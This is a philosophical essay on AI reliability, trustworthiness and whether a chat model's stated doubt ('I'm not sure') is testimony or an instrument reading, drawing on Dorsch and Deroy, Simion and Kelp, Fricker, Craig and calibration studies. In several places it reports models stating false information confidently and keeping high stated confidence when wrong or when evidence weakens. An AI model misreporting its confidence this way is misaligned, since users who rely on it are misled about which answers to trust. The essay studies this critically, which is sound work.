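Dorsch and Deroy describe reliability as consistent competence, which is first-order reliability. They mention a 2022 study by Kawakami and colleagues in which users thought a screening tool was unreliable because its score seemed to change at random when they reran it on what looked like the same information.

They infer from this definition that a reliable system must monitor itself. It must evaluate its own decisions against an internal model of how it should perform, then use the evaluation to revise the model, which must govern its later decisions. In the human version of this process, which psychologists call procedural metacognition, feedback about how well people are doing guides what they do next without any explicit thought about their own minds. Dorsch and Deroy call machines with a similar design "quasi-metacognitive".

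The inference is too strong, because a pocket calculator is consistently competent at arithmetic without monitoring anything. Dorsch and Deroy seem willing to accept something like the conclusion that a calculator is not reliable, since another footnote excludes automated systems that do not learn, on the ground that they cannot meet the paper's standard of reliability. But the Allegheny tool may not meet that standard without human help either. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method that learns a weight for each piece of data and then applies the same weights until someone refits it. If the county's families or its reporting habits change, the staff have to notice that the scores have gone wrong.

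It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, when conditions change or some cases are harder than others, someone or something has to keep track of where the system fails. The screener also has to see the result, and a system could monitor itself perfectly without ever showing it to her. The case for communicating reliability therefore depends on what she needs in order to decide, and would hold even if reliability did not require self-monitoring.

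### A second score

Dorsch and Deroy propose that the tool show, beside its score, how reliable the process that produced it was. They prefer to call this second number a "reliability score" because "confidence" suggests a mind. The screener would treat a score of 18 out of 20 with 80% reliability differently from an 18 with 20%. The tool would also give an explanation, such as a parent's recent drug charges, and state what would change without it. For instance, it might state that the reliability score would drop to 20% if the charges were not in the file. Dorsch and Deroy also cite experiments in which such scores helped people decide when to rely on a system.

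They offer the F1 score as one measure for the second number, describing it as a measure of a model's confidence in a particular prediction. It cannot do this job because it summarises how well a system did on a whole set of cases. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly, with recall, the share of cases needing a flag that got one. Suppose the tool flags 80 families correctly and 20 wrongly in a test, and misses 40 it should have flagged. Its precision is 80/100 = 0.80 and its recall is 80/120 = 0.67. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73.

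The screener learns nothing from 0.73 about the child in the file before her, because the number would be the same beside every file. Model A's constant 75% has the same defect. The chance that a flag is correct was 0.80 in the test, not 0.73. The F1 score also leaves out the families that the tool was right not to flag. If there were 860 of those, then 40 of the 900 unflagged families, about 4%, needed a flag. If there were only 60, then 40 of the 100 unflagged families did. The F1 score is 0.73 either way, although an unflagged file would deserve much more suspicion in the second case. Accuracy and the area under the curve, which Dorsch and Deroy also list, describe whole systems too.

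Their argument still holds if the second number comes from the individual case, and they mention that logistic regression gives a probability for each case. This is enough for a system that answers yes or no, because a screener can use the probabilities to choose which answers to check, as Model B's user does.

The Allegheny tool's first score already expresses a likelihood, so printing the probability beside it would mostly repeat it. The second number would have to show how well founded the first one is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning* (Newen, 2025) describes the usual distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing itself. The tool might estimate a 50% likelihood for two families. The county has ten years of records on the first, and about half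 of the many similar families later came into contact with services. The second arrived from abroad last month and its file is almost empty, so 50% is little more than a guess. A useful second score would be high for the first family and low for the second, and the screener would have more reason to depart from the tool's estimate for the second.

Even a perfect second score would apply only to what the tool predicts, which is whether services will become involved. The screener needs to know whether a child is in danger. Dorsch and Deroy describe parents in custody disputes who repeatedly report each other. The tool's score rises as reports accumulate, and it might correctly predict, with well-founded confidence, that services will become involved again, even though the child could be safe. Communicating reliability is therefore enough only if the tool is reliable at predicting what the screener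 needs to know.

### Tasks without a known right answer

Dorsch and Deroy restrict their proposal to systems trained on data with a "ground truth", meaning correct outcomes that engineers can compare with the system's own. This restriction matters for chat models because a language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. The text supplies the correct word, but its statements may be false. A developer can still test the finished model on exam questions or on medical cases with known diagnoses. The argument applies to such questions, with a confidence level for each answer serving as the second score.

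Many requests, such as writing a eulogy or advising someone on whether to move in with her ailing father, have no known answer. A confidence figure of 70% would mean little until the user had decided what would count as a good eulogy or a good decision. Other requests can be checked only in part. A letter contesting a parking fine makes claims about deadlines and rules, which the user can check, but there may be no right answer for its tone. The model could usefully give its confidence in each claim, but a single figure for the whole letter would be hard to interpret.

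New tasks are a more serious problem. Dorsch and Deroy can do without trust because engineers test the Allegheny tool on one task before anyone uses it, but people constantly give chat models tasks that nobody has tested them on. The user is then like someone whose partner has never cut hair, except that on Dorsch and Deroy's view the model has no good character to make up for the missing record. The model's most useful signal might be that it has no record on this kind of task. Developers could train a model to give that signal, but they would have to show that it does so for tasks unlike those in its training.

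### Obligations that come from a function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) keep the word "trustworthy". They begin with the many official lists that call for AI to be safe, fair, transparent, explainable and so on. The lists don't include reasons for choosing each property, so nobody can tell whether transparency, for example, belongs on them.

They explain trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and hold that a machine's obligations come from its function. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there is a way it ought to work. If it beats too slowly, it is malfunctioning, regardless of whether it has motives. The stronger a system's disposition to meet its obligations in a task, the more trustworthy it is at that task. How strong the disposition must be for the system to count as trustworthy depends on who is speaking and why. Ann's patients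 and her hospital's managers, for example, may mean different things when they call her a trustworthy physician.

Machines can have two kinds of function. A design function is what the designer intended the machine to do. An etiological function is what machines of that type have done that benefited people and helps explain why such machines still exist. Cutting is both the design function and the etiological function of a knife. Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological function overrides the design function when the two conflict.

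Simion and Kelp argue against a version of Hawley's view on which a machine's commitments come from its design, using the example of a cancer-detection system whose design leaves out the simplest tumours. The system works exactly as its designer planned, but it fails to meet an obligation, because cancer-detection systems continue to exist because they find tumours. If commitments came from design, a bad enough design would commit the machine to very little. Simion and Kelp also imagine a self-driving car that refuses every journey. It leaves no commitment unfulfilled, but nobody would call it trustworthy, and it does not count as trustworthy on their account.

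In their 2023 paper, Simion and Kelp accept that AI can be trustworthy without having anything like a will. Dorsch and Deroy would prefer another word, and propose that scientists and policymakers say "trustworthy" only where it means more than "reliable". On Simion and Kelp's account it does mean slightly more, because the faulty cancer system reliably carries out its design and is still untrustworthy. But one could also describe that fault by saying that the system is unreliable at what it is for. The account adds a way of working out what a system is for.

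### Two criticisms and the replies

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, argues that the account works for cancer detection because the system's function is to represent the world accurately. Other systems have other functions. If only accurate representation counts, AlphaCode, a program-writing system from Google DeepMind, cannot be trustworthy, because its function is to write code that works. If every function counts, YouTube's recommendation system, which is optimised to keep people watching, is as trustworthy as possible when it does that perfectly, even by recommending conspiracy theories.

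Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, accept that every function counts. They say the recommendation system can be fully trustworthy at keeping people watching, though not at preventing conspiracy theories, which is not part of its function. They compare it to a gang member who is trustworthy as a gang member because he promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. In their view, moral norms apply to whether and how people should use the system, but not to how trustworthy it is.

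The reply is consistent, but it makes "trustworthy" much less useful to the person watching. She wants to know whether she can rely on the recommendations, and hearing that the system is trustworthy at keeping her watching is more of a reason for caution. Policymakers who ask for trustworthy AI presumably also want her to have recommendations she can rely on.

The other criticism is that having a function does not by itself create an obligation. In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi imagines that a bioengineer creates a human being with a mind made for navigating vehicles, and that she owes her survival to her skill at it. Navigation is her function by design and by history, yet she has no obligation to navigate. Choi asks why a satellite navigation system should have one.

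Kelp and Simion answer that a thing ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a navigation system that nobody installs in a car breaches no obligation. This deals with idle machines but not with Choi's navigator, who could be healthy and sitting in a working car and still be free to refuse. Carter gives a better answer, which is that the account needs only the sense of "ought" in which a heart ought to pump blood. In that sense the navigator perhaps ought to navigate, but she is still morally free to refuse.

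However, an obligation in this thin sense cannot support much of a complaint. If a navigation system sends a driver into a lake, he can say that it did not work as it should. But if he thinks someone has wronged him, Ryan would tell him to complain to the manufacturer. Kelp and Simion suggest that AI might even be able to betray people, because its function entitles them to expect things of it, not merely to predict what it will do. By the same reasoning, a failing heart could betray its owner, but people who say this are usually speaking figuratively.

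### Whether signalling doubt is part of a system's function

Choi also thinks that a machine's disposition to do more than it has to should count towards its trustworthiness. Kelp and Simion reply with an example of two nurseries that have identical records, but one also gives the children a sticker at the end of the week. Parents may reasonably prefer the one with stickers, but it is no more trustworthy than the other. On this view, if signalling doubt is not part of a system's function, doing it does not make the system more trustworthy.

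Simion and Kelp discuss explanations but not signals of doubt. They think a credit-scoring system probably has an obligation to be explainable, because people who fail to get a mortgage need to know how to improve their chances. They think a cancer-detection system need not explain much to patients, who would not understand the explanation. But a patient who could not follow an explanation can still use a signal of doubt about her result, because she can ask for another test.

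On this account, a property counts towards trustworthiness if it is part of the way of working that has kept systems of that type in existence. Whether signals of doubt count therefore depends on why the systems were kept. If hospitals have kept a type of scanning software because it passes unclear scans to a radiologist, then flagging unclear scans is part of its function. But if they have kept it because it is quick and usually right, the flags are useful without being part of its function.

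The history of chat models could give them the wrong function. Carter wrote in 2023 that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT for fluent conversation, at the expense of accuracy where the two conflicted. Developers have since worked hard on accuracy, but suppose people keep returning to chat models mainly because they enjoy confident answers. Confident answering would then help to explain why the models still exist, which would make it their etiological function. Even a model designed to admit doubt would be malfunctioning whenever it said "I'm not sure".

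Simion and Kelp could reply by appealing to their view that the human practice of telling people things has survived because it gives hearers knowledge. On that view, someone who tells others what she doesn't know is misusing the practice. If chat models survive for the same reason, a model that presents a guess as a fact is failing in its function. Why a model survives may depend on the product. A medical reference service probably lasts because its answers are true, but a companion app may last for some other reason.

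A system's etiological function depends on what buyers and users have kept and why, so nobody can simply decide it. A product released last month has little history of its own, so its function depends largely on whether one classes it with chatbots or with medical advisers. According to Kelp and Simion, another of their critics, Rune Nyrup, would derive a system's obligations from the norms that ought to govern the practice it takes part in. Patients' need to know which diagnoses are doubtful could then create an obligation whatever the system's history. Kelp and Simion object that machines have replaced workers in factories without becoming subject to moral norms. This objection is weak here because the norm need not be moral. For example, a weighing machine ought to show when a load is beyond its range, though nobody thinks this makes it a moral agent.

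Institutions can also change the history. If hospitals bought only systems whose signals of doubt had passed a test, those signals would in time help to explain why the systems existed, and signalling doubt would become part of their function. But that function could not be the hospitals' original reason for requiring the test, because it would exist only as a result of their purchases. The reason would have to come from what doctors and patients need.

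Another approach is to put uncertainty on the list directly. In November 2025, the computer scientists Carina Newen and Emmanuel Müller and the philosopher Albert Newen published a reliability profile in the journal *Topoi* that does this and is meant to apply to people and institutions as well as machines. TU Dortmund University's *Six Criteria for the Reliability of AI* lists its dimensions: how well a system does its main task, how transparent it is, how uncertain its data and models are, how far it is physical or virtual, how far the user communicates with it, and how far it can have an obligation to the user. A system is assessed on each dimension separately instead of getting a single verdict. The team thinks systems such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars have severe deficits on most dimensions.

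Because performance and uncertainty are separate dimensions, a system could do well on one and badly on the other. Albert Newen complains that ChatGPT "invents information without making that clear", which means it fails to signal its errors as well as making them. But TU Dortmund University explains the uncertainty dimension as how reliable the data and models are and how secure they are against misuse. Like an F1 score, these properties describe a whole system, so a hospital could rate a system highly on them and still have no warning about a particular scan that the system has misread.

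Simion and Kelp would ask why uncertainty belongs on this list. One reason, given in Carina Newen's dissertation, is that people's trust in a system should match how well it performs, and information about uncertainty can help them adjust that trust. Dorsch and Deroy want a second score for the same reason. The screener in Allegheny County would need that score whether or not anyone called her tool trustworthy.

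## Is a model's "I'm not sure" testimony or an instrument reading?

A screener who sees a reliability score beside a risk score knows she is reading two numbers from a machine. Someone who asks a chat model about a painkiller gets a sentence, such as "I'm fairly sure the limit is four grams a day, but check the label". A pharmacist might use the same words, and most customers would believe her without asking how often she had been right when she was "fairly sure". Before trusting a thermometer, they would want that kind of record, or at least to know that someone had tested it. So what a user needs to know before relying on the model's doubt seems to depend on whether it is more like the pharmacist's remark or the thermometer's reading.

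The pharmacist's remark is testimony, since she means her customers to take her word for it.

### What a hearer needs before believing a speaker

Suppose Maria asks a man on a railway platform whether the next train stops at her station, and he says it does. Reductionists think she needs her own evidence that he is probably right. She may have found that people waiting on platforms usually know their trains, or noticed his season ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines reductionism as the view that other sources of belief, together with ordinary inference, can justify relying on testimony. David Hume seems to have held this view. Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology* quotes a passage in which he says our confidence in testimony comes only from observing that people's reports usually match the facts.

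Anti-reductionists think Maria may believe the man without such evidence unless she has a defeater, which is new information that removes or weakens her reason for the belief. She would have one if she saw that he was holding last year's timetable. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility*, describes this position as a right to assume that a speaker is trustworthy except in special circumstances. She rejects it, and in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others* (2014) she argues that people have to find out by observation whom to trust and when.

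Reductionists and anti-reductionists about testimony disagree less about chat models than about strangers. A reductionist would ask for evidence that a model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. Anti-reductionists think we may trust testimony by default, often because we belong to a community whose members learn from one another, and it is unclear whether a model belongs to that community. Even if the default did extend to models, anyone who has read the evaluations has a reason not to rely on it, since at least one leading model reports more than 90% confidence in almost all its answers. A user who has never heard of such results might still be entitled to trust the model, but that would not protect her from its errors.

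In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran concentrates on what the man does for Maria by telling her. If she saw him pick up his bags as the train came in, she could infer that he expected it to stop. When he tells her that it stops at her station, he freely takes responsibility for the truth of what he says. Moran thinks this gives her a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Whether it is a good reason still depends on other things, such as whether he knows the line.

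On this view, a speaker who says "I'm not sure" limits what she takes responsibility for. If the man says "I think so, but I'm not sure" and the train goes straight through, Maria has less to complain about than if he had said yes. A model's hedge can limit its responsibility only if the model can take responsibility at all. If it can't, neither "I'm certain" nor "I'm not sure" gives its user any assurance, and the two differ only in what they indicate about the answer.

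### Being right and being recognisable as right

Edward Craig starts from the problem of finding someone to ask. He thinks people use the concept of knowledge to mark out approved sources of information. *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* (MacBain, 2004) explains that Craig's good informant believes the right answer and also has some property that inquirers can detect and that correlates with being right. If Maria wants to know where a train stops, a passenger who knows is little use to her unless she can tell him from the passengers who don't.

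On this view, part of an informant's role is to have something like second-order reliability. Model B's "95%" is a detectable property of this kind, but Model A's 75% is not, because it is the same for every answer.

Craig thinks communities require the correlation to be very strong, because someone who recommends an informant doesn't know what will depend on the answer. Richard Feldman objects that this standard is too high for someone who only wants to know where to get good coffee. Giving a percentage with each answer avoids the need for a single standard, because the same user can act on a 70% answer about coffee and refuse to act on a 70% answer about a drug dose.

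The detectable property can be something other than what informants say about themselves. Maria might pick out a man because he is wearing a railway uniform. Craig's account therefore supports asking for some sign of correctness, but not necessarily self-assessment. With a chat model, though, self-assessment is often the only sign available, because its right and wrong answers are equally fluent.

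Jonathan Dancy objects that recognisability may not belong to the concept of a knower. A sick person wants a doctor she can recognise, but a doctor whom nobody recognises is still a doctor. Craig allows the requirement to weaken as people recommend informants to one another, so that an informant need only be recognisable to someone. Dancy may be right about the concept, but people who need an informant still have to find one.

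Craig would not call a chat model an informant, because he reserves that term for cooperating people who understand why someone is asking. Anything else people can learn from is a source of information, and Craig ties the concept of knowledge only to informants. The man on the platform is an informant when he tells Maria it is raining, and a source when she works it out from his wet coat. But a source can also be more useful if it has a sign that shows when it is right. For example, a thermometer that sometimes sticks would be better with a light that came on whenever it stuck.

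For Fricker, proper telling requires more than reliability. *How to Make Invidious Distinctions Amongst Reliable Testifiers* (2015) describes telling as offering one's word, which only people who know what they state can properly do. She argues that a hearer who accepts a speaker's word commits herself to thinking that the speaker knows. Jennifer Lackey replies in *Reliability and Knowledge in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2015) that the theory of testimony should focus on the speaker's reliability instead.

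The disagreement bears on whether second-order reliability is a separate requirement. Model C was right 90 times in 100 and gave 99% confidence every time. On Fricker's view, a person who spoke like that would have asserted ten things she did not know, however good her overall record was. To follow Fricker's rule, she would need to be able to tell what she knows from what she is guessing. If only reliability matters, 90% might be good enough, and she could be a good source of testimony without that ability.

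### Intention, accountability and respect for the hearer

Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", but Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, points out that Fricker thinks a passenger can go on believing them after learning that a machine produced them. Someone can therefore deny that a model's words are testimony and still accept that people can learn from them. Freiman finds three common reasons for the denial: machines have no intentions, nobody can assess them as rational and responsible speakers, and they are not proper objects of trust. The third reason repeats the dispute about trust and reliance.

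In a well-known argument about intention, Bernard Williams held that to assert something is to decide whether to say what one believes, and that a system with no beliefs cannot make that decision. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and argues that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless. In his view, users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. They can still learn from the game, just as someone can learn where the town of Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot and looking at the arch of the foot.

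Diaries are a problem for the argument from intention. Freiman cites Lackey's example of Sylvia Plath's diaries, which became public after her death, although she may never have intended anyone to read them. Lackey counts a communication as testimony if a hearer can reasonably take it as conveying information, whether or not the speaker intended this. A chat model's answer seems to meet this condition, and Lackey excludes it only by adding that testimony comes from persons. But Plath did mean something by what she wrote, so the example shows only that testimony doesn't require an intention to inform a reader.

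Accountability matters more for stated doubt. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and other agents can sanction it. They accept that some fine-tuned models may meet the first requirement, but argue that these models fail the second. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) break the second requirement into three conditions: hearers must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker.

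To show why the last condition is necessary, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it responds, but it still seems wrong to say that they punish it or that it asserts anything, because nothing is bad for a thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn think current language models are in the same position. Training on human ratings changes their behaviour, but there is little reason to think they are conscious or care about anything.

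People are honest about how confident they are partly because they risk losing credibility if they aren't. A surgeon who is often certain and often wrong will lose referrals, so she has a reason to admit doubt even to a patient who doesn't know her record. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, a model has no such reason. Training can imitate the effect of one, but only if the people who rate the model's answers penalise misplaced certainty and don't simply prefer a confident tone.

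Someone other than the model might be answerable for what it outputs. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, where the father makes the request through her. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's role, since no one chose or approved the particular sentence. But a developer could vouch for a general claim, such as that answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time on certain kinds of question. That would be the company's testimony about an instrument, like a manufacturer's guarantee that a thermometer is accurate to half a degree.

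*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that this kind of solution misdescribes how people talk to chatbots, because users cannot make sense of the exchange without attributing the words to the chatbot itself. The paper therefore favours a broader notion of responsibility over denying that chatbots speak. But a broader notion would still leave the chatbot with nothing to lose, and having something to lose is what makes the surgeon's certainty informative.

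Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, bases a different argument on respect. Cooperative speakers are disposed to consider the hearer's conversational goal and act on it, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. Anyone who receives this respect in a joint activity owes it in return, and someone who benefits from a partner's consideration but gives none is "mooching". Since nobody owes present-day language models this respect, Almotahari concludes that the models do not have it for their users and so are not cooperative speakers. He thinks they therefore cannot make assertions, because people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating.

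A critic could accept that people owe models nothing and still reject Almotahari's conclusion. Chat models often adjust their answers to what the user is trying to find out. Either this is the disposition Almotahari describes, in which case having it does not create a moral claim, or it only resembles that disposition. He takes the second view, because he thinks the moral claim is essential to respect. Even if he is right, it follows only that models transmit knowledge in a different way, perhaps as reliable clocks do. A user deciding whether to act on a model's "I'm not sure" would still need to know how reliable the model is when it says this.

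### Extending the concept, or treating models as if they were speakers

Freiman accepts that machines lack intentions and responsibility, and proposes a new category, AI-testimony, that requires neither. An output must meet three conditions to qualify: it states a proposition or lets the hearer infer one, an AI generates and delivers it with no other human directly involved, and the hearer experiences it much as she would testimony from a person. A phone that reads out a text from someone's brother fails the second condition because the brother wrote it. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction fails the same condition. A chat model's "I'm about 70% sure" meets all three.

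A user can't tell from these conditions whether to believe the AI. When Freiman defines how someone gains knowledge by AI-testimony, he adds only that the proposition must be true. Taken literally, his definition means that a user would gain knowledge from an unreliable chatbot's lucky guess.

In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) argues more broadly that new categories do little to answer people's questions about AI. They can also leave out important cases. Suppose a student generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in. Her professor realises that a language model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because a human selected the essay, it might not count as AI-testimony.

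Bell suggests treating an AI as if it were a human testifier, while accepting that it is not one, and borrows three conditions for doing so from Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science. The person and the AI must have similar observable properties. Those properties must produce or justify the feature of interest in the person. And there must be no known difference between the two that would break this connection in the AI. Someone choosing between two medical models can then compare them as they would two doctors, by their past records, biases and whether other sources agree with them. The analogy holds because a doctor's inner life is irrelevant to this comparison.

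Bell's list of similarities pairs an expert's assertions with AI outputs marked as high confidence, but this pairing is less secure. People take a doctor's "I'm not sure" seriously partly because they assume that she is sincere and has some idea of what she does and doesn't know. Bell lists sincerity among the human properties with no counterpart in AI, and whether models have access to their own states is disputed. Under Bell's own rules, a user may not treat a model's doubts as she treats a doctor's until someone has shown that these differences don't matter.

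Williams and Bayne prefer to say that chatbots are partly speakers. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is on the way to making an assertion, although she may not grasp the norms of assertion or care about her reputation. Chatbots have a different mix of the features that make someone a speaker. Unlike a thermometer, they can defend a claim, explain it and withdraw it. Williams and Bayne also cite experiments on Llama models that found patterns of internal activity tracking whether a statement was true. Shifting this activity made the models treat false statements as true, so the patterns behaved somewhat like beliefs.

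In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) focuses on how users treat a model's output rather than on what the model is. She says a user regards a source as a testifier when she takes its words at face value, and as an instrument when she interprets them. Someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06, for example, usually concludes that it is about five to two, because she allows for error. She can do the same with a person or a chatbot. A user who has learned that Model C's "99%" means "right nine times in ten" regards the model as an instrument, even though the figure came in a sentence.

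Iizuka also calculates how much a hearer gains by being selective. Suppose a chatbot's statements are true with probability a, and the hearer accepts true ones and ignores false ones with probability b. The chance that a statement she accepts is true is ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)). If a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, this is 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93%. If b is only 0.5, no better than a coin toss, the chance stays at 60%. Good signals of doubt from the model would raise b. Iizuka warns that people's ability to filter may not transfer to AI, because machines may not show the signs of error that people show.

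### Whether calibration is the wrong standard for words

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats stated confidence as testimony in models that answer questions about images. The paper accepts that calibration suits measurement-like signals, such as the probabilities a network computes for each possible answer, but argues that judging a sentence like "I'm 95% sure" by calibration is a category error. On the paper's account, that sentence is a witness's report of what it saw, and should be judged by the reasons for it and by any defeaters, which are considerations that undermine it.

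The paper proposes three norms for such reports: sensitivity to defeaters, a link between confidence and the reasons given for it, and coherence between the image and the words. Suppose a model identifies a bird as a kingfisher with 95% confidence and cites its blue back and long bill. If someone covers the bill, the confidence should fall because one of the two reasons is gone. It should also fall if a credible caption says the bird is a painted decoy, but not just because the user asks "Are you sure?" three times.

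The paper illustrates these norms with a probe of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, on 30 image-classification items. The test added visual noise, covered parts of images, challenged the model's answers in text and applied pressure without new information. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the images were mildly degraded, its stated confidence stayed near the top of the scale even though the evidence it cited had become weaker. The paper concludes that the model is not yet trustworthy as a perceptual witness.

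Thirty items are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. If a model showed some fault on 15 of 30 randomly chosen items, the true rate could plausibly be between about a third and two thirds. The probe also covers only one model and one kind of task. High confidence in a mildly degraded image is not always a fault, since a kingfisher may still be unmistakable in a slightly grainy image. The paper does report that calibration revealed overconfidence, so the model's figures were too high overall.

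*Know What You do not Know* (2025) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4V, as it looked for something unusual in a picture. With a clean image it correctly reported a tag on an ear, with 95% confidence. With a noisy version it reported nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

Many researchers treat such percentages as readings to score. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues evaluated the stated confidence of three categories of vision-language model in four task domains. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), for example, the prompt repeats the model's answer, asks how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100 and requests only a number. A program takes the first whole number in the reply and divides it by 100. That analysis excludes replies without a number, often ones where the model wrote something like "somewhat confident". These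 made up 4% to 11% of replies, depending on the model and test. If models use words rather than numbers mainly on hard images, the remaining replies will give too favourable a picture.

There is a good argument for scoring a model's stated confidence even if it is testimony. Glenn Brier published his score in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is telling people something, and they can ask for her reasons, but it also makes sense to check whether it rains on 70% of such days. Instruments can also be sensitive to defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt a report. The circle around the user's position on many phone maps is an instrument reading, and it grows when buildings block the satellite signal.

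Lackey's *Norms of Credibility* (2018) supports a similar conclusion from the hearer's side. She argues that a single epistemic norm could govern belief, even though we ought to treat persons and other things differently in important ways. If Lackey is right, a user needs good grounds to believe either the pharmacist or the model, even if she owes the pharmacist a courtesy she doesn't owe the model.

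The perceptual-testimony paper is more convincing when it claims that a calibration score can miss something. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every image, and is right on 95% of the clean ones and 65% of an equal number of noisy ones. It is perfectly calibrated overall, although its confidence doesn't change with the noise. Someone who treats the confidence figures as instrument readings could find this fault by scoring clean and noisy images separately.

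It is harder to tell this way whether a model's confidence depends on the reasons it gives. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. It varied parts of the model's written reasoning and measured how much the spread of its confidence scores changed, with 0 meaning no change. For confidence in what the model had seen, the change was 0.1 or less in about 64–73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, that share rose to about 70–79%, so the training did not strengthen the link between confidence and reasoning and may have weakened it. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that a developer could improve a model's confidence scores without making them depend on the model's reasoning.

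### Keeping a record and asking questions

A user who treats a model's stated doubt as an instrument reading needs a record of how reliable that doubt has been. Iizuka cites Ernest Sosa's two conditions for believing an instrument. It must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as its past results or another person's word. For a chat model, the record would have to cover the same version of the model and similar questions. A good record on medical exams would not show what "80% sure" means in an answer about parking law.

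A witness can also answer questions. If Maria asks the man on the platform how he knows, "I take this train every day" is a much better answer than "I think I saw it on the board". She can ask a chat model too, but she needs a separate record to know how useful its reply is. Suppose Model B gave 40 answers with 45% confidence, 18 of them right, and its user asks for the reasons behind each one. If B then withdraws 18 of the 22 wrong answers and only 3 of the right ones, 15 of the remaining 19 are right, or 79%, and asking helped. If B withdraws every answer or none, the user is no better off. The fact that B replies in sentences doesn't show the user which result to expect.

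Asking a model why it is unsure is most useful when there is no record of how often it is right. For example, a model might give someone a deadline for contesting a parking fine and add "I'm not sure", when no one has measured its accuracy on her council's deadlines. If she asks why it is unsure, it might reply that the council may have changed its rules last year. She can look that up. Her belief about the deadline will then rest on the council's own notice, whether or not the model's explanation was the real cause of its doubt.

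## The view that a model should report its internal confidence

When a model answers "I'm not sure" to a question about a parking deadline, the user would like the answer to reflect the model's internal state rather than a habit of sounding modest. Yona and colleagues therefore want a model's words to match its internal confidence. They think this faithful uncertainty is a more realistic goal than building a model that always knows when it is wrong.

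Their argument concerns short factual questions with clear answers, put to a model that cannot look anything up. Many of the facts are obscure, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. Models have become much better at answering such questions, but Yona and colleagues think this is mostly because they store more facts, rather than because they are better at detecting which facts they lack.

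*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) found both kinds of progress by looking at exam questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 27B had confidently got wrong. But on the 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong, its confidence averaged 91%, so it had become more accurate without becoming less confident when wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but average confidence on the remaining errors fell from 89% to 81%. The claim therefore fits Gemma better than Opus, although 81% is still far too high for answers that are all wrong.

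### Hallucination as confident error

Yona and colleagues use "hallucination" only for confident errors, meaning false information given without a suitable warning, while many researchers use it for any false statement by a model. Suppose a bridge opened in 1934. A model that states it opened in 1931 is hallucinating by their definition. If the model answers "possibly 1931, but check", it is still wrong, but it has offered the user a hypothesis.

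In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for much the same definition. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

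Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detection methods flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors. A method could therefore look successful largely by catching mistakes the model had already warned the user about.

A developer could also eliminate hallucinations, in the new sense, by adding "I'm not sure" to every answer. Yona and colleagues reject this because the same warning on every answer, like Model A's constant 75%, would not help the user decide which answers to trust. The warning has to vary with the model's internal confidence, so they need a way to measure that confidence.

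### What "I am confident" would mean

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. To measure a model's internal confidence in an answer, researchers ask the question again several times and calculate the share of new answers that don't contradict the first. If a model says that Barack Obama was born in 1961, and 8 of 20 further answers give a different year, its internal confidence is 12/20, or 0.6. An answer of "August 4, 1961" would not count as a contradiction.

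The researchers then measure how confident the wording sounds, using the probability that a reader would give to the answer being true, judging only from the language. They usually have another language model estimate this. The faithfulness of a response is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers across its claims. "He was born in 1961" might sound 95% certain, which would leave a gap of 0.35 and a faithfulness of 0.65. "Probably 1961" would score closer to 1. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same calculation to each step of a model's written reasoning, since confidence can rise and fall from step to step.

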